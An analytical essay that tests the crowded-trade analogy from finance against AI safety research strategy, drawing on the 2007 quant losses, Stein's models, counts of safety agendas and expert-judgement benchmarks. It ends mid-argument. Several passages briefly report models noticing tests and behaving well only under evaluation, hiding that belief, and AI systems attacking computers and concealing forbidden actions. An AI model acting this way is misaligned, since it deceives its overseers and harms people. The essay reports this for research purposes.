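# Where the crowded-trade analogy fails for AI safety strategy

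## What a crowded trade is, and the argument that AI safety research resembles one

A crowded trade is a position held by so many similar investors that they move its price against themselves when they enter or leave it together. Leaving is the dangerous part, because when a few holders have to sell, the price drops and the other holders all take losses, some large enough to make more of them sell. The idea comes from the study of hedge funds and banks, but a similar one now appears in discussions of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Research groups in that field watch the same evidence about AI progress and rely on a small set of funders, so they might all back one strategy and then all drop it at about the same time.

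Whether the comparison is any good depends on how a crowded trade harms investors. Crowding is hard to define because every purchase is somebody else's sale, so no trade can have more bought than sold, as *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) points out. It seems to matter who is on the same side, since investors who use similar methods and borrow from similar lenders will tend to sell together. The paper lists three costs for such investors: they compete for the same excess returns and so earn less, they trade in the same direction at the same time and so pay more to trade, and one investor's liquidation can set off the next.

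### The quant losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds (private funds that invest for institutions and rich clients) suffered unprecedented losses. They ran quantitative long/short strategies, using computer models to pick many stocks to buy and many to sell short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The funds kept the two sides equal in size so that a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. They were also outside the American mortgage business, which was already in trouble. Press reports put the month's losses at 5% to 30% for some of the most consistently profitable of these funds. Meanwhile, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both 7 and 8 August.

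Outsiders cannot see a hedge fund's books. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore built a stand-in, a simple strategy of the same general kind whose results anyone can compute from stock prices. If $R_{i,t-1}$ is yesterday's return on stock $i$, and $R_{m,t-1}$ is yesterday's average return across all $N$ stocks, then today's holding of stock $i$ is

$$\omega_{it} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

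The strategy buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners, each in proportion to its distance from the average, and the holdings sum to zero. It makes money when those gaps close the next day. It loses money when they widen, which is what happens while some large holder is selling out over several days. That makes it a decent detector of other people's liquidations. On some 3,600 American stocks it gave these returns:

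| August 2007 | Test strategy | Same strategy at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

(The weekly figures simply add up the daily ones. With compounding, the leveraged week comes to −5.52%.)

A loss of 0.43% in a week is small, but real funds were badly hurt that same week. Explaining why requires a few financial terms.

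A stock's price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on, and a large seller in a hurry will push it down regardless of what the company is worth. Funds mark to market, meaning they revalue each holding at its current price, so a fall counts as a loss at once even if they sell nothing. One fund's hurried selling therefore causes losses for every other fund that owns the same stocks. Many funds did own the same stocks, and Khandani and Lo point out that quantitative managers studied the same historical data, found the same regularities in it, and often ran the same commercial risk software.

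Leverage means borrowing to hold a position larger than one's own capital. The usual measure for these funds adds the long and short positions and divides by capital, so $100 million long and $100 million short on $25 million of capital is leverage of 8:1. A $2 million profit on those positions is a return of 8%, but it would be only 2% on the $100 million of capital that ordinary American margin rules require. This is why the figures in the right-hand column of the table are four times those in the left.

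Funds had come to need borrowing to keep up their returns. The test strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, while the money in the two relevant categories of one hedge-fund database rose above $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the fall partly to competition and partly to changes in technology and market structure. To match the strategy's 1998 return in 2007, a manager would have needed leverage of almost 9:1. Crowding had already cut profits as funds entered the trade, and managers responded by borrowing more, which made exiting much more dangerous.

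A margin call is a lender's demand for more collateral after a loss, and it can force the borrower to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own capital and $800 million of positions, long and short together. At the returns in the table, it loses about $16 million over Tuesday and Wednesday. That leaves $84 million of capital supporting much the same positions, a ratio of about 9.5:1. If its lender will not go beyond 8:1, the fund must find $16 million of new capital or close about $128 million of positions. Closing them means selling the stocks it owns and buying back the stocks it shorted, which hurts any fund with similar holdings. If that second fund has to sell as well, the result is a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and so forces other holders to sell. *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability* (2020) firmly distinguishes such sales, which happen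 in stressed markets and on bad terms, from ordinary buying and selling to adjust a portfolio.

The sequence that Khandani and Lo propose fits this pattern. One or more large portfolios were liquidated suddenly on 7 and 8 August, perhaps because their owners faced margin calls on mortgage-related losses elsewhere. The timing is suggestive because funds take several business days after a month ends to finish marking their portfolios to market, so these may have been the first days on which managers had to deal with their July losses. Other funds saw unexplained losses and cut their own positions before Thursday's opening, some by choice and some because they had broken their lenders' limits. These cuts, each prudent on its own, together produced Thursday's loss.

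Then the selling stopped and prices moved most of the way back. Funds gained on Friday only from the positions they still held. A fund that held its full 8:1 position all week lost 1.7%, using the table's simple addition. One that halved its position before Thursday's opening lost about 7.8%. One that kept its full position until Thursday's close and then sold everything lost about 25%, even if everything it believed about the stocks was right.

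The same test strategy was almost unaffected in August 1998. That month Russia defaulted on its bonds, and a similar spiral of margin calls and forced sales in bond markets caused ruinous losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo offer three explanations for the difference and think all of them may be partly right: in 1998 fewer firms ran both bond and stock strategies, less money was invested in the stock strategies, and the funds borrowed less. If so, the cascade required large amounts of money, borrowing and a link to a market already in distress, as well as similar positions.

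Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and based solely on indirect evidence, and describe the paper as closer to an evolving case study than to formal research. A second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used transactions data and changed the account somewhat. It dates the start of the unwinding to July and the more sustained burst of selling to the morning of 6 August. It keeps the forced-selling explanation but adds that, starting on 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew their capital, which reduced demand and made the forced selling worse.

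*Presidential Address* (Stein, 2009) distinguishes two harms that occurred together in this episode. The first arises because a trader often cannot know how many others are entering the same trade, and some strategies lack a fundamental anchor, an independent estimate of the asset's value that would show when the trade has become too crowded. The second comes from borrowing. A trader chooses the amount of leverage that suits them, but if it ends in forced selling, other holders bear part of the cost.

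### The argument carried over to AI safety

No published work seems to make the whole case that AI safety is a crowded trade. The five premises below reconstruct that case as "the crowding argument". Here, a research agenda means a line of safety work with its own method and its own explanation of how it would reduce risk.

1. Safety groups choose strategy from the same signals, above all capability signals: evidence about how fast AI is advancing that bears on which safety strategy is best.
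2. No group can see how many others are making the same choice.
3. A common shock makes the groups move together. This is correlated switching.
4. Each group's move worsens the position of the rest.
5. So the field is fragile in the way a crowded trade is, and it should pay for diversity, by keeping some agendas alive that look less promising than the favourite.

The philosopher Toby Ord has come closest to making this argument. *Toby Ord on where AI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarises an interview in which Ord wants the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date at which AI might transform the world. Ord accepts choosing one date to work towards, but thinks it is a mistake to treat that date as certain while "letting everyone else make the same bet". In an earlier essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord suspects that people already working on the transition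 to advanced AI have gone beyond hedging against its early arrival and are actively betting on it. Ord is not sure, because "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work". This suspicion is very nearly premise 2. But Ord worries about a gap in coverage, where AI arrives late and too few people have done the slow work. That concern doesn't involve anyone selling or harming others by leaving, so premises 3 and 4 are missing.

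Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, reach premise 5 more quickly. *Uncorrelated Bets* takes its advice to spread effort directly from hedge-fund investing, though commenters dispute whether charitable work compounds the way money does. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* warns that less variety in the field's intellectual background makes it more likely that "everyone is making correlated mistakes". In reply, a researcher who had started safety work before reading the field's standard texts doubted that the field was such a monoculture.

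An argument about layered defences looks similar but is different. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that stacking several safety techniques on an AI system helps only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. If they all share the same failure modes, the extra layers add nothing. This is a reason for variety in the finished techniques, but it doesn't depend on crowding, since it would hold even if every group had chosen its agenda in isolation and never changed it.

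How plausible are the premises on their face? Premise 1 has decent support. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, describes how the value of a strategy depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now look best if that happens by the end of 2027. Outreach to school and university students, or building a safety community in China, looks better if it happens in 2035 or 2045. A group that changes its forecast therefore has a reason to change its strategy. (The "leverage" in that title means expected impact for a given effort, a common usage in AI safety. It has nothing to do with borrowing, and everywhere else here the word keeps its financial sense.)

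Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive move together to some extent. Ord's essay reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average predicted wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. It also says that since 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting advanced AI soon, has moved his forecast later, while Ege Erdil, who expects a long wait, has moved his earlier. Two people whose forecasts start far enough apart can respond to the same news by moving in opposite directions.

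The best evidence of common influences also counts against premise 2. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members share funders, offices and friends, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024 (it is also Transformer's main funder). The article concludes that research gathers around a few small clusters when it should be more diversified. That may be right, but people who share offices can see much of what their colleagues are doing, while hedge funds could not see one another's secret positions. As Ord says, people in the field may still be unable to see how much of its total effort rests on one view of the future.

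Instances of switching support premise 3 but do not prove it. Over about a year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it could test on practical tasks. The team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and called on other researchers to join it. If many do, the switching will be correlated. But one team's change does not establish a common shock. An open invitation would also be unusual in a crowded trade, where a fund that plans to sell has good reason to keep quiet.

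Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and it has a mild reading and a strong one. On the mild reading, the hundredth group to join an agenda adds less than the tenth did, much as the test strategy's returns shrank while money poured in. That is congestion, and it wastes effort without making anything collapse. On the strong reading, one group's departure damages the groups that stay, so badly that some of them have to leave too. Only the strong reading yields the fragility in premise 5, and to get it the argument needs research counterparts for the machinery of August 2007. The obvious candidates are these:

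| Financial term | Supposed counterpart in AI safety research | Premise it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A group's commitment of staff and years to a research agenda | 1 |
| Trading signal | A capability signal, such as a new model or a shift in forecasts | 1 |
| Fundamental anchor | An independent estimate of how much an agenda reduces risk | 2 |
| Mark to market | Reassessing an agenda as soon as new evidence arrives | 3 |
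| Price | An agenda's standing with funders and recruits | 4 |
| Leverage | Plans that depend on grants or goodwill not yet secured | 3 and 4 |
| Margin call | A funder's or employer's demand for results on pain of losing support | 3 and 4 |
| Fire sale | Groups abandoning an agenda under pressure, which lowers its standing and pushes others out | 4 |

Some of these pairings are strained, and every row is open to objection, but most objections would prove little because a difference matters only if it makes one of the five premises false. For example, safety researchers draw salaries and want to prevent a catastrophe, whereas fund managers want to make money, but all five premises could be true of people with either motive.

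The most obvious difference is that nobody trades research agendas on an exchange. Premise 4 therefore fails if one group's exit can hurt another only through a price, but it can still hold if lost funding or lost recruits do the same damage. Similarly, premise 3 depends on whether safety groups face anything like a margin call, because a group that can sit out a bad month does not have to move when the others do. If one premise fails, the others can still hold. Without premise 4, safety groups might still all choose the same agenda and all be wrong about it, but one group's exit would not force another to abandon its work.

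## Research has no market price

In a crowded trade, the market price passes one holder's losses on to the rest, as it did in August 2007. It can also keep people out, because a bargain shrinks as more people buy it and latecomers can see that little is left. Research agendas have no price, so they have neither mechanism. This weakens premise 4 of the crowding argument, which requires some way for one group's exit to hurt the others. But it strengthens premise 2, that no group can see how many others are making the same choice.

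### How a trade can fill up unnoticed

Even in markets, prices do not always keep investors out of a crowded trade. *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Stein, 2009), the presidential address that distinguished crowding from leverage, includes a small model of how this can happen.

Some news arrives that changes a stock's true value by $V$. Ordinary investors underreact to it, so their trading moves the price by only $(1-\theta)V$, where $\theta$ is the fraction of the news they miss. Arbitrageurs, professional traders who try to profit from other people's mispricing, know about this habit and expect a price that has risen to rise further. But they cannot see $V$. They see only the price move $P$, so they follow a rule: for every unit the price has risen, buy $\phi$ units. Write $n$ for arbitrage capacity, the amount of money following the rule. If each unit bought lifts the price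 by one unit, then

$$P=(1-\theta)V+n\phi P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{(1-\theta)V}{1-n\phi}$$

The arbitrageurs' own buying is part of the price move they are reacting to. They could allow for this if they knew $n$, but they don't. A given rise may mean that ordinary investors have moved the price and it has further to rise, or that other arbitrageurs have already pushed it too far.

In Stein's numerical example, $\theta$ is 0.4, and capacity is 0 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. Set $V$ to 1. With no arbitrage at all, the price rises by 0.6 and always stops 0.4 short. Now suppose arbitrage is unlimited, in the sense that arbitrageurs keep raising $\phi$ until the trade no longer makes money on average. Each arbitrageur's holding is proportional to the price move, and the profit per unit is value minus price. Breaking even therefore requires

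$$0.8\times 0.6\times(1-0.6)+0.2\times P_5\times(1-P_5)=0$$

where $P_5$ is the price move when capacity is 5. The solution is $P_5=1.6$, which corresponds to $\phi=0.125$.

| Arbitrage capacity | Probability | Price move | Gap from true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 too low |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 too high |

The average gap is $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6=0.44$. With no arbitrage it was 0.40, so on average the arbitrageurs have pushed the price further from value.

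The damage comes from not knowing the capacity, $n$. If capacity were always 1, arbitrageurs would settle on $\phi=0.4$ and the price would be exactly right. The damage also depends on the odds. If capacity were equally likely to be 0 or 5, the same calculation would give an average gap of 0.30, and arbitrage would be an improvement. Crowding does more harm when it is rare and heavy, because a trader who usually has no competitors can use an aggressive rule.

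Some trades avoid this problem because traders can see the available profit. If two shares carry claims on the same company's profits but trade at different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and short the more expensive one. The spread narrows as other traders do the same, and once it closes there is no reason to enter. That spread is a fundamental anchor. If the arbitrageurs in Stein's example could see true value, they would stop buying when the price reached it. The average gap would be 0.32, all of it from times when no arbitrageurs were present.

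(An anchor limits entry, but it doesn't protect a holder who has to sell early. Long-Term Capital Management held many trades with visible spreads, and in 1998 the spreads widened.)

A real trade without an anchor arose when MSCI, whose share indices many funds copy, changed how it weighted the companies in them. It announced the change well in advance and made it in two steps, at the end of November 2001 and the end of May 2002. Anyone could work out which stocks the index-copying funds would have to buy and sell. The obvious trade was to trade before the funds did, buying the stocks whose weight would rise and shorting those whose weight would fall. This lost 6.18% around the first step and gained 6.30% around the second.

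A trader could estimate how much the index funds would need to buy, but not how many other traders had already bought the same stocks to sell to those funds. If too many had, that would explain the loss in 2001, and the later gain would make sense if the traders who lost money then stayed away. Two events can't prove this explanation, but they show that a public timetable helps little when traders don't know how many others have entered.

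### What carries over to research

When a fund is forced to sell a stock, other holders lose money even if nothing is wrong with the stock. Leaving a research agenda has no such effect. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, other groups' correct findings about neural networks remained correct. The team's reasons might persuade others to leave, and an exit can also deprive an agenda of funding and researchers. Premise 4 could hold through any of these effects, but each needs its own evidence, and none is automatic, unlike the funds' losses in August 2007.

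Entry also works differently in research, because extra researchers cannot make a true result false or overpriced. The most surprising result in Stein's model is that traders can leave a market less accurate than they found it, as in the example where the gap is 0.6 in the crowded state and 0.4 in the empty one. That result has no obvious counterpart in research, where it is hard to find a question that fifty groups left in a worse state than if none had studied it. The fifty groups do duplicate work and leave questions elsewhere unstudied, but even the duplication is partly useful because independent repetition catches mistakes.

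Some research tools are exceptions because they lose value with use. A public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models, is less informative once its tasks have leaked into the models' training data. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) keeps a set of eight research tasks private for this reason. In such cases, one group's use makes the benchmark less valuable to others. But benchmarks are a small part of the field, and their makers can protect them by restricting access.

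Premise 2 holds up better. A group can see only an agenda's activity, such as papers, job advertisements and new organisations. Activity resembles the price move $P$ in Stein's model, because it rises when an agenda is promising and also when many people have reacted to earlier activity. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, was a new agenda in 2025 and soon produced a stream of papers. A newcomer could take these papers as a sign that there was plenty to discover or that many people were already working on it. A spread narrows when another trader joins the trade, but nothing in the stream of papers narrows when another group joins the agenda.

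A research group that joins an agenda too late also doesn't take a loss the way a late trader does. The MSCI traders learned within days that something had gone wrong, and had six months to think about it before the second step. Researchers in a crowded agenda can keep publishing sound papers and may never find out that their work made little difference. Overcrowding is therefore less painful in research than in markets, and probably slower to correct.

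### Counting the people

An arbitrageur in Stein's market knows neither $n$ nor $V$, but learning either would be enough. One who knew $n$ could infer $V$ from the price, and one who knew $V$ would not need $n$. A research group has no price to infer from, so it needs to know both how many people already work on an agenda and how much good one more would do.

The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, comes closest to counting researchers by agenda, though its staffing estimates are rough. Its 2025 edition divides the field into about 70 agendas. One is iterative alignment, which improves a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its outputs. The review estimates that the teams doing this at most large AI companies total more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense".

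By comparison, a public count of the whole field from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. It included 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. One agenda in the first count is therefore nearly as large as all technical safety work in the second. The two counts probably define safety work differently, with only the first including most of the people who train commercial models to behave well. A group asking whether iterative alignment is full will get very different answers depending on whether it counts those people.

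The September 2025 count is also a poor guide to individual agendas because it puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. It lists one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Readers pointed to both overcounting and undercounting. Someone at an institute listed with 25 staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on questions specific to advanced AI. An academic pointed out that the count leaves out many safety researchers because they work at organisations not labelled as safety organisations.

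The Shallow Review is more careful about agendas, but its *Methodology* page explains why even a careful count is hard to use. Work may belong to one agenda because of similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". People can belong to several agendas at once, so a reader can't add up the headcounts. The review uses only public information, which leaves out anything companies keep private, and its taxonomy changes from year to year. The review has around 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, but *Methodology* attributes the increase both to a larger field and to a more thorough search, so a reader can't take it as a measure of the field's growth.

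The count is also out of date by the time anyone acts on it. The 2025 edition covers work up to the end of November 2025, in a field that was growing by around 20% a year. This delay is tolerable for a slow-moving agenda, but much less so if many groups switch agendas at once, which is when the count matters.

Still, these figures are far better than anything the quantitative funds had in 2007. A researcher can see that hundreds of people work on iterative alignment and only a handful on some theoretical agendas. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that groups know nothing about one another. It holds in the weaker sense that groups can tell a huge agenda from a tiny one but can't tell whether a medium-sized one has just doubled.

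### Asking experts what an agenda is worth

Even a perfect headcount wouldn't show whether an agenda needs more people, because one with 500 may still be short of staff while one with five may have enough. Somebody has to judge the value of the work. The best available test of how well safety researchers do this comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which needed expert judgements to build a benchmark for AI models.

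The study started from 93 real proposals for four-month projects in an Anthropic fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals. After some questions were added by hand and the weaker ones removed, 45 remained, and the model wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four of them read each proposal, scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

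To see whether the judgements were reliable, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair that had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. This matters because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. For proposals answering the same question, the results were as follows:

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
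|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement rose clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers felt sure of their judgements after talking. The 83% comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

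The finished benchmark keeps only clear cases, in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and in most pairs the two proposals answer different questions. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. That is a reasonable standard for testing a machine, but a group choosing between agendas cannot discard the unclear cases, so its position is closer to the top row of the table than to the 77%.

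Experts may do better than 53% on real agendas. The proposals came from one model and had been through several rounds of selection for quality, so many may have been about equally good. The raters also worked fast. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement estimated that they spent about 10 minutes per proposal, which matches the paper's timetable of 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the text, and more time would fix most of those.

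It would not fix the 23% of disagreements that came from different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. These questions divide supporters of rival agendas, and they are probably harder to settle for a whole agenda than for a four-month project.

The raters' agreement also doesn't show that they were right. Nobody checked whether the preferred projects would do more to reduce risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could. All ten raters came from two hubs, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. If people at those hubs tend to overrate some line of work, the raters will share the same error. A fundamental anchor has to be independent of the enthusiasm it is meant to check, and a panel drawn from the field may share that enthusiasm.

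### Asking AI models instead

An AI judge might be more independent and would be cheaper, but so far the models do poorly on this test. The best one that Baig and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

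With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Some of the shortfall arose because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question posed, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. The benchmark measures agreement with ten experts, so a model that disagreed with them could in principle be right. But a group looking for an anchor would need some reason to trust such a model over the experts, and the benchmark cannot provide one.

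Models are much better at research once somebody has chosen the problem. In TasteVal, the model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat it, reaching the experts' scores with less than half the compute for experiments and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published but mostly fail to pick better questions.

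If that split lasts, agendas will become easier to pursue but no easier to choose between. Headcounts will also become less useful, because a team of five whose models design and run its experiments may do as much work as fifty people did a few years ago but still appear in the surveys as five.

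## Research agendas face no margin calls

In August 2007, borrowing made funds sell at the same time (premise 3 of the crowding argument) and made their sales dangerous to other funds (premise 4). A research group doesn't borrow to hold an agenda, but whether that defeats the two premises depends on what borrowing adds to a crowded trade.

### Why funds borrow too much

Besides its model of crowding, Stein's 2009 address has a second model, in which leverage causes the harm. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers.

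Many funds each hold $100 million of stock, which they can pay for with investors' capital or with loans. Capital costs one percentage point a year more than loans because investors want to be paid for bearing risk. Each year there is a 10% chance of a shock, after which lenders want their money back and every fund must sell the stock it bought with loans. The more stock the funds sell in total, the lower the price they get. They sell at 5% below the stock's value if they have all borrowed half its cost, and at 8% below if they have all borrowed 80%, the most that lenders allow.

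A fund that borrows 80% while the others borrow 50% saves $800,000 a year. Its expected loss from forced sales is 10% of 5% of $80 million, or $400,000, so it comes out $400,000 ahead. The same sum for the other cases gives this table:

| Expected yearly gain from borrowing | Others borrow 50% | Others borrow 80% |
|---|---|---|
| This fund borrows 50% | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| This fund borrows 80% | $400,000 | $160,000 |

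A fund does better by borrowing to the limit, whatever the others do. But when they all do so, each gains $160,000. If they all stopped at 50%, each would gain $250,000. A fund's own sales barely move the price, so it ignores the small loss they cause each of the others, and those losses add up. The result also depends on capital costing more than a loan. Otherwise, borrowing would save nothing and no fund would take the risk. Stein concludes that rules on capital may help in some cases.

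The table treats the forced sales as a single event, but in practice they come in rounds. Suppose the funds own stock worth $L$ times their capital and their lenders will not let that ratio rise. If the price falls by a fraction $r$, a fund must sell a fraction $(L-1)r$ of its holdings to get back to $L$. At 5:1, for example, a 2% fall means selling 8%. Now suppose that when the funds sell a fraction $f$ of their holdings, the price falls by $\lambda f$. The first fall then causes a second one of $\lambda(L-1)r$, which causes a third, and the total is roughly

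$$r+\lambda(L-1)r+\lambda^2(L-1)^2r+\dots=\frac{r}{1-\lambda(L-1)}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, selling a tenth of the holdings lowers the price by 1%. An initial fall of 2% stays at 2% if nobody has borrowed, but grows to 3.3% at 5:1 leverage and 6.7% at 8:1. At 11:1, the sum of the successive falls has no limit, and the selling stops only when outsiders buy.

The spiral therefore requires a loss that the fund must record at once, a lender who can demand repayment ($L$ above 1), and sales that lower the value of what others hold ($\lambda$ above 0). If any of these is missing, the first fall in value does not cause another.

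### The same conditions in research

A research agenda can go badly for a long time before anyone records a loss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to break another network's internal activity into separate, readable features. The team could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity, and it found designs that scored better, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. The team later felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the technique could work as hoped.

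The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected detectors built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It now recommends giving each project an objective task and checking after about two weeks whether exploratory work is making progress. This is as close as research comes to marking to market, but it is voluntary. A researcher who fails the check can carry on, and the team's own advice allows one extension.

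The lender is missing altogether. A group that has put three years into an agenda has spent its own time, and nobody can demand the three years back. In the terms of the formula, $L$ is 1. (A funder whose own wealth has fallen may cut a grant, but that pressure starts with money and could hit an agenda that was going well.)

As for $\lambda$, when one group leaves an agenda, other groups' findings remain as sound as before, and those who stay may even benefit. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to look for less explored settings because more of the easy discoveries are left there. An agenda that others are leaving becomes such a setting, at least if it had any easy discoveries to begin with.

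So a disappointing result forces nobody out, and the more natural worry is that groups will leave too late. The same team thinks many researchers persist too long on unproductive work. It also expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven basic science, since that is what many researchers most enjoy. Fund managers can also get attached to a trade, but a margin call can force them to sell.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement, who had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years, complained that the approach had dominated for a long time and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Sceptics tend to say this in hindsight, and this one would presumably have stopped the work before it produced the partial successes that the team still values. But if the complaint is even partly right, interpretability researchers needed more pressure to leave the approach than they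 had.

### Did anything force the interpretability teams to move?

Interpretability is a good test because two of its best-known teams have changed direction, and both have explained why in public.

Google DeepMind's team announced its move on 1 December 2025 and gave several reasons. AI models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the large models and long chains of reasoning that now mattered. The team also thought advanced AI might arrive within two to five years, and preferred work that would be useful by then. That last reason is a capability signal of the kind described in premise 1, but the team said it would want quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away.

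Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, after years of work across the field, did no better.

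The team seems to have changed direction by choice. It considered whether it needed to prove its usefulness to Google, and answered that it had a lot of autonomy and thought this was the best approach. A team under pressure might say the same, so the way it left its old work is better evidence. A fund facing a margin call has days to act and sells what it must, whereas this team took a year and kept the parts of the old work that it found useful. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Its members also disagree about how much basic science to do, which is hard to reconcile with an order from management.

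Anthropic's team described its own change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the previous year it had turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and other needs had become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

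The team had better tools for this than before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for training one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

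Of the two moves, Anthropic's looks more like a response to pressure, since a company whose models misbehave has an obvious use for people who can look inside them. But the pressure came from other work becoming more valuable. Anthropic was like an investor who sells one holding to buy a better one, which isn't a forced sale even if the first holding has disappointed.

The two teams moved in the same direction for overlapping reasons, which is some evidence of correlated switching. But their announcements came a year apart, whereas the quantitative funds of 2007 cut their positions within days. The rest of the field also did not rush to follow. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the DeepMind team's Neel Nanda, describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and reports Nanda's view that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Shallow Review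 of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on the newer approach. Four days after the DeepMind announcement, a post called *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on the same forum.

### Reputation as a weak margin call

A defender of the crowding argument can reply that researchers have something like lenders. The people who decide whether to hire them or renew their grants will judge them partly by the agenda they work on. If those people lose faith in an agenda, a researcher may have to leave it regardless of the evidence.

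*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990; the same Stein) gives the classic model of this kind of pressure. Managers care about their reputation for ability in the labour market, and under certain conditions they copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. This is rational for the manager but bad for society. A manager may do it even when fairly sure that the others don't know better, which distinguishes it from copying people because they may be better informed.

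The mechanism depends on how employers interpret agreement. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that smart managers all see a piece of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Suppose half of all managers are smart and all the smart ones get the same signal, for or against an investment, while each of the others tosses a coin. Two managers decide in turn, each following their own signal. Two smart managers always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. Before the investment pays off or fails, an employer should put the chance that the second manager is smart at 60% if the two agree and 33% if they disagree.

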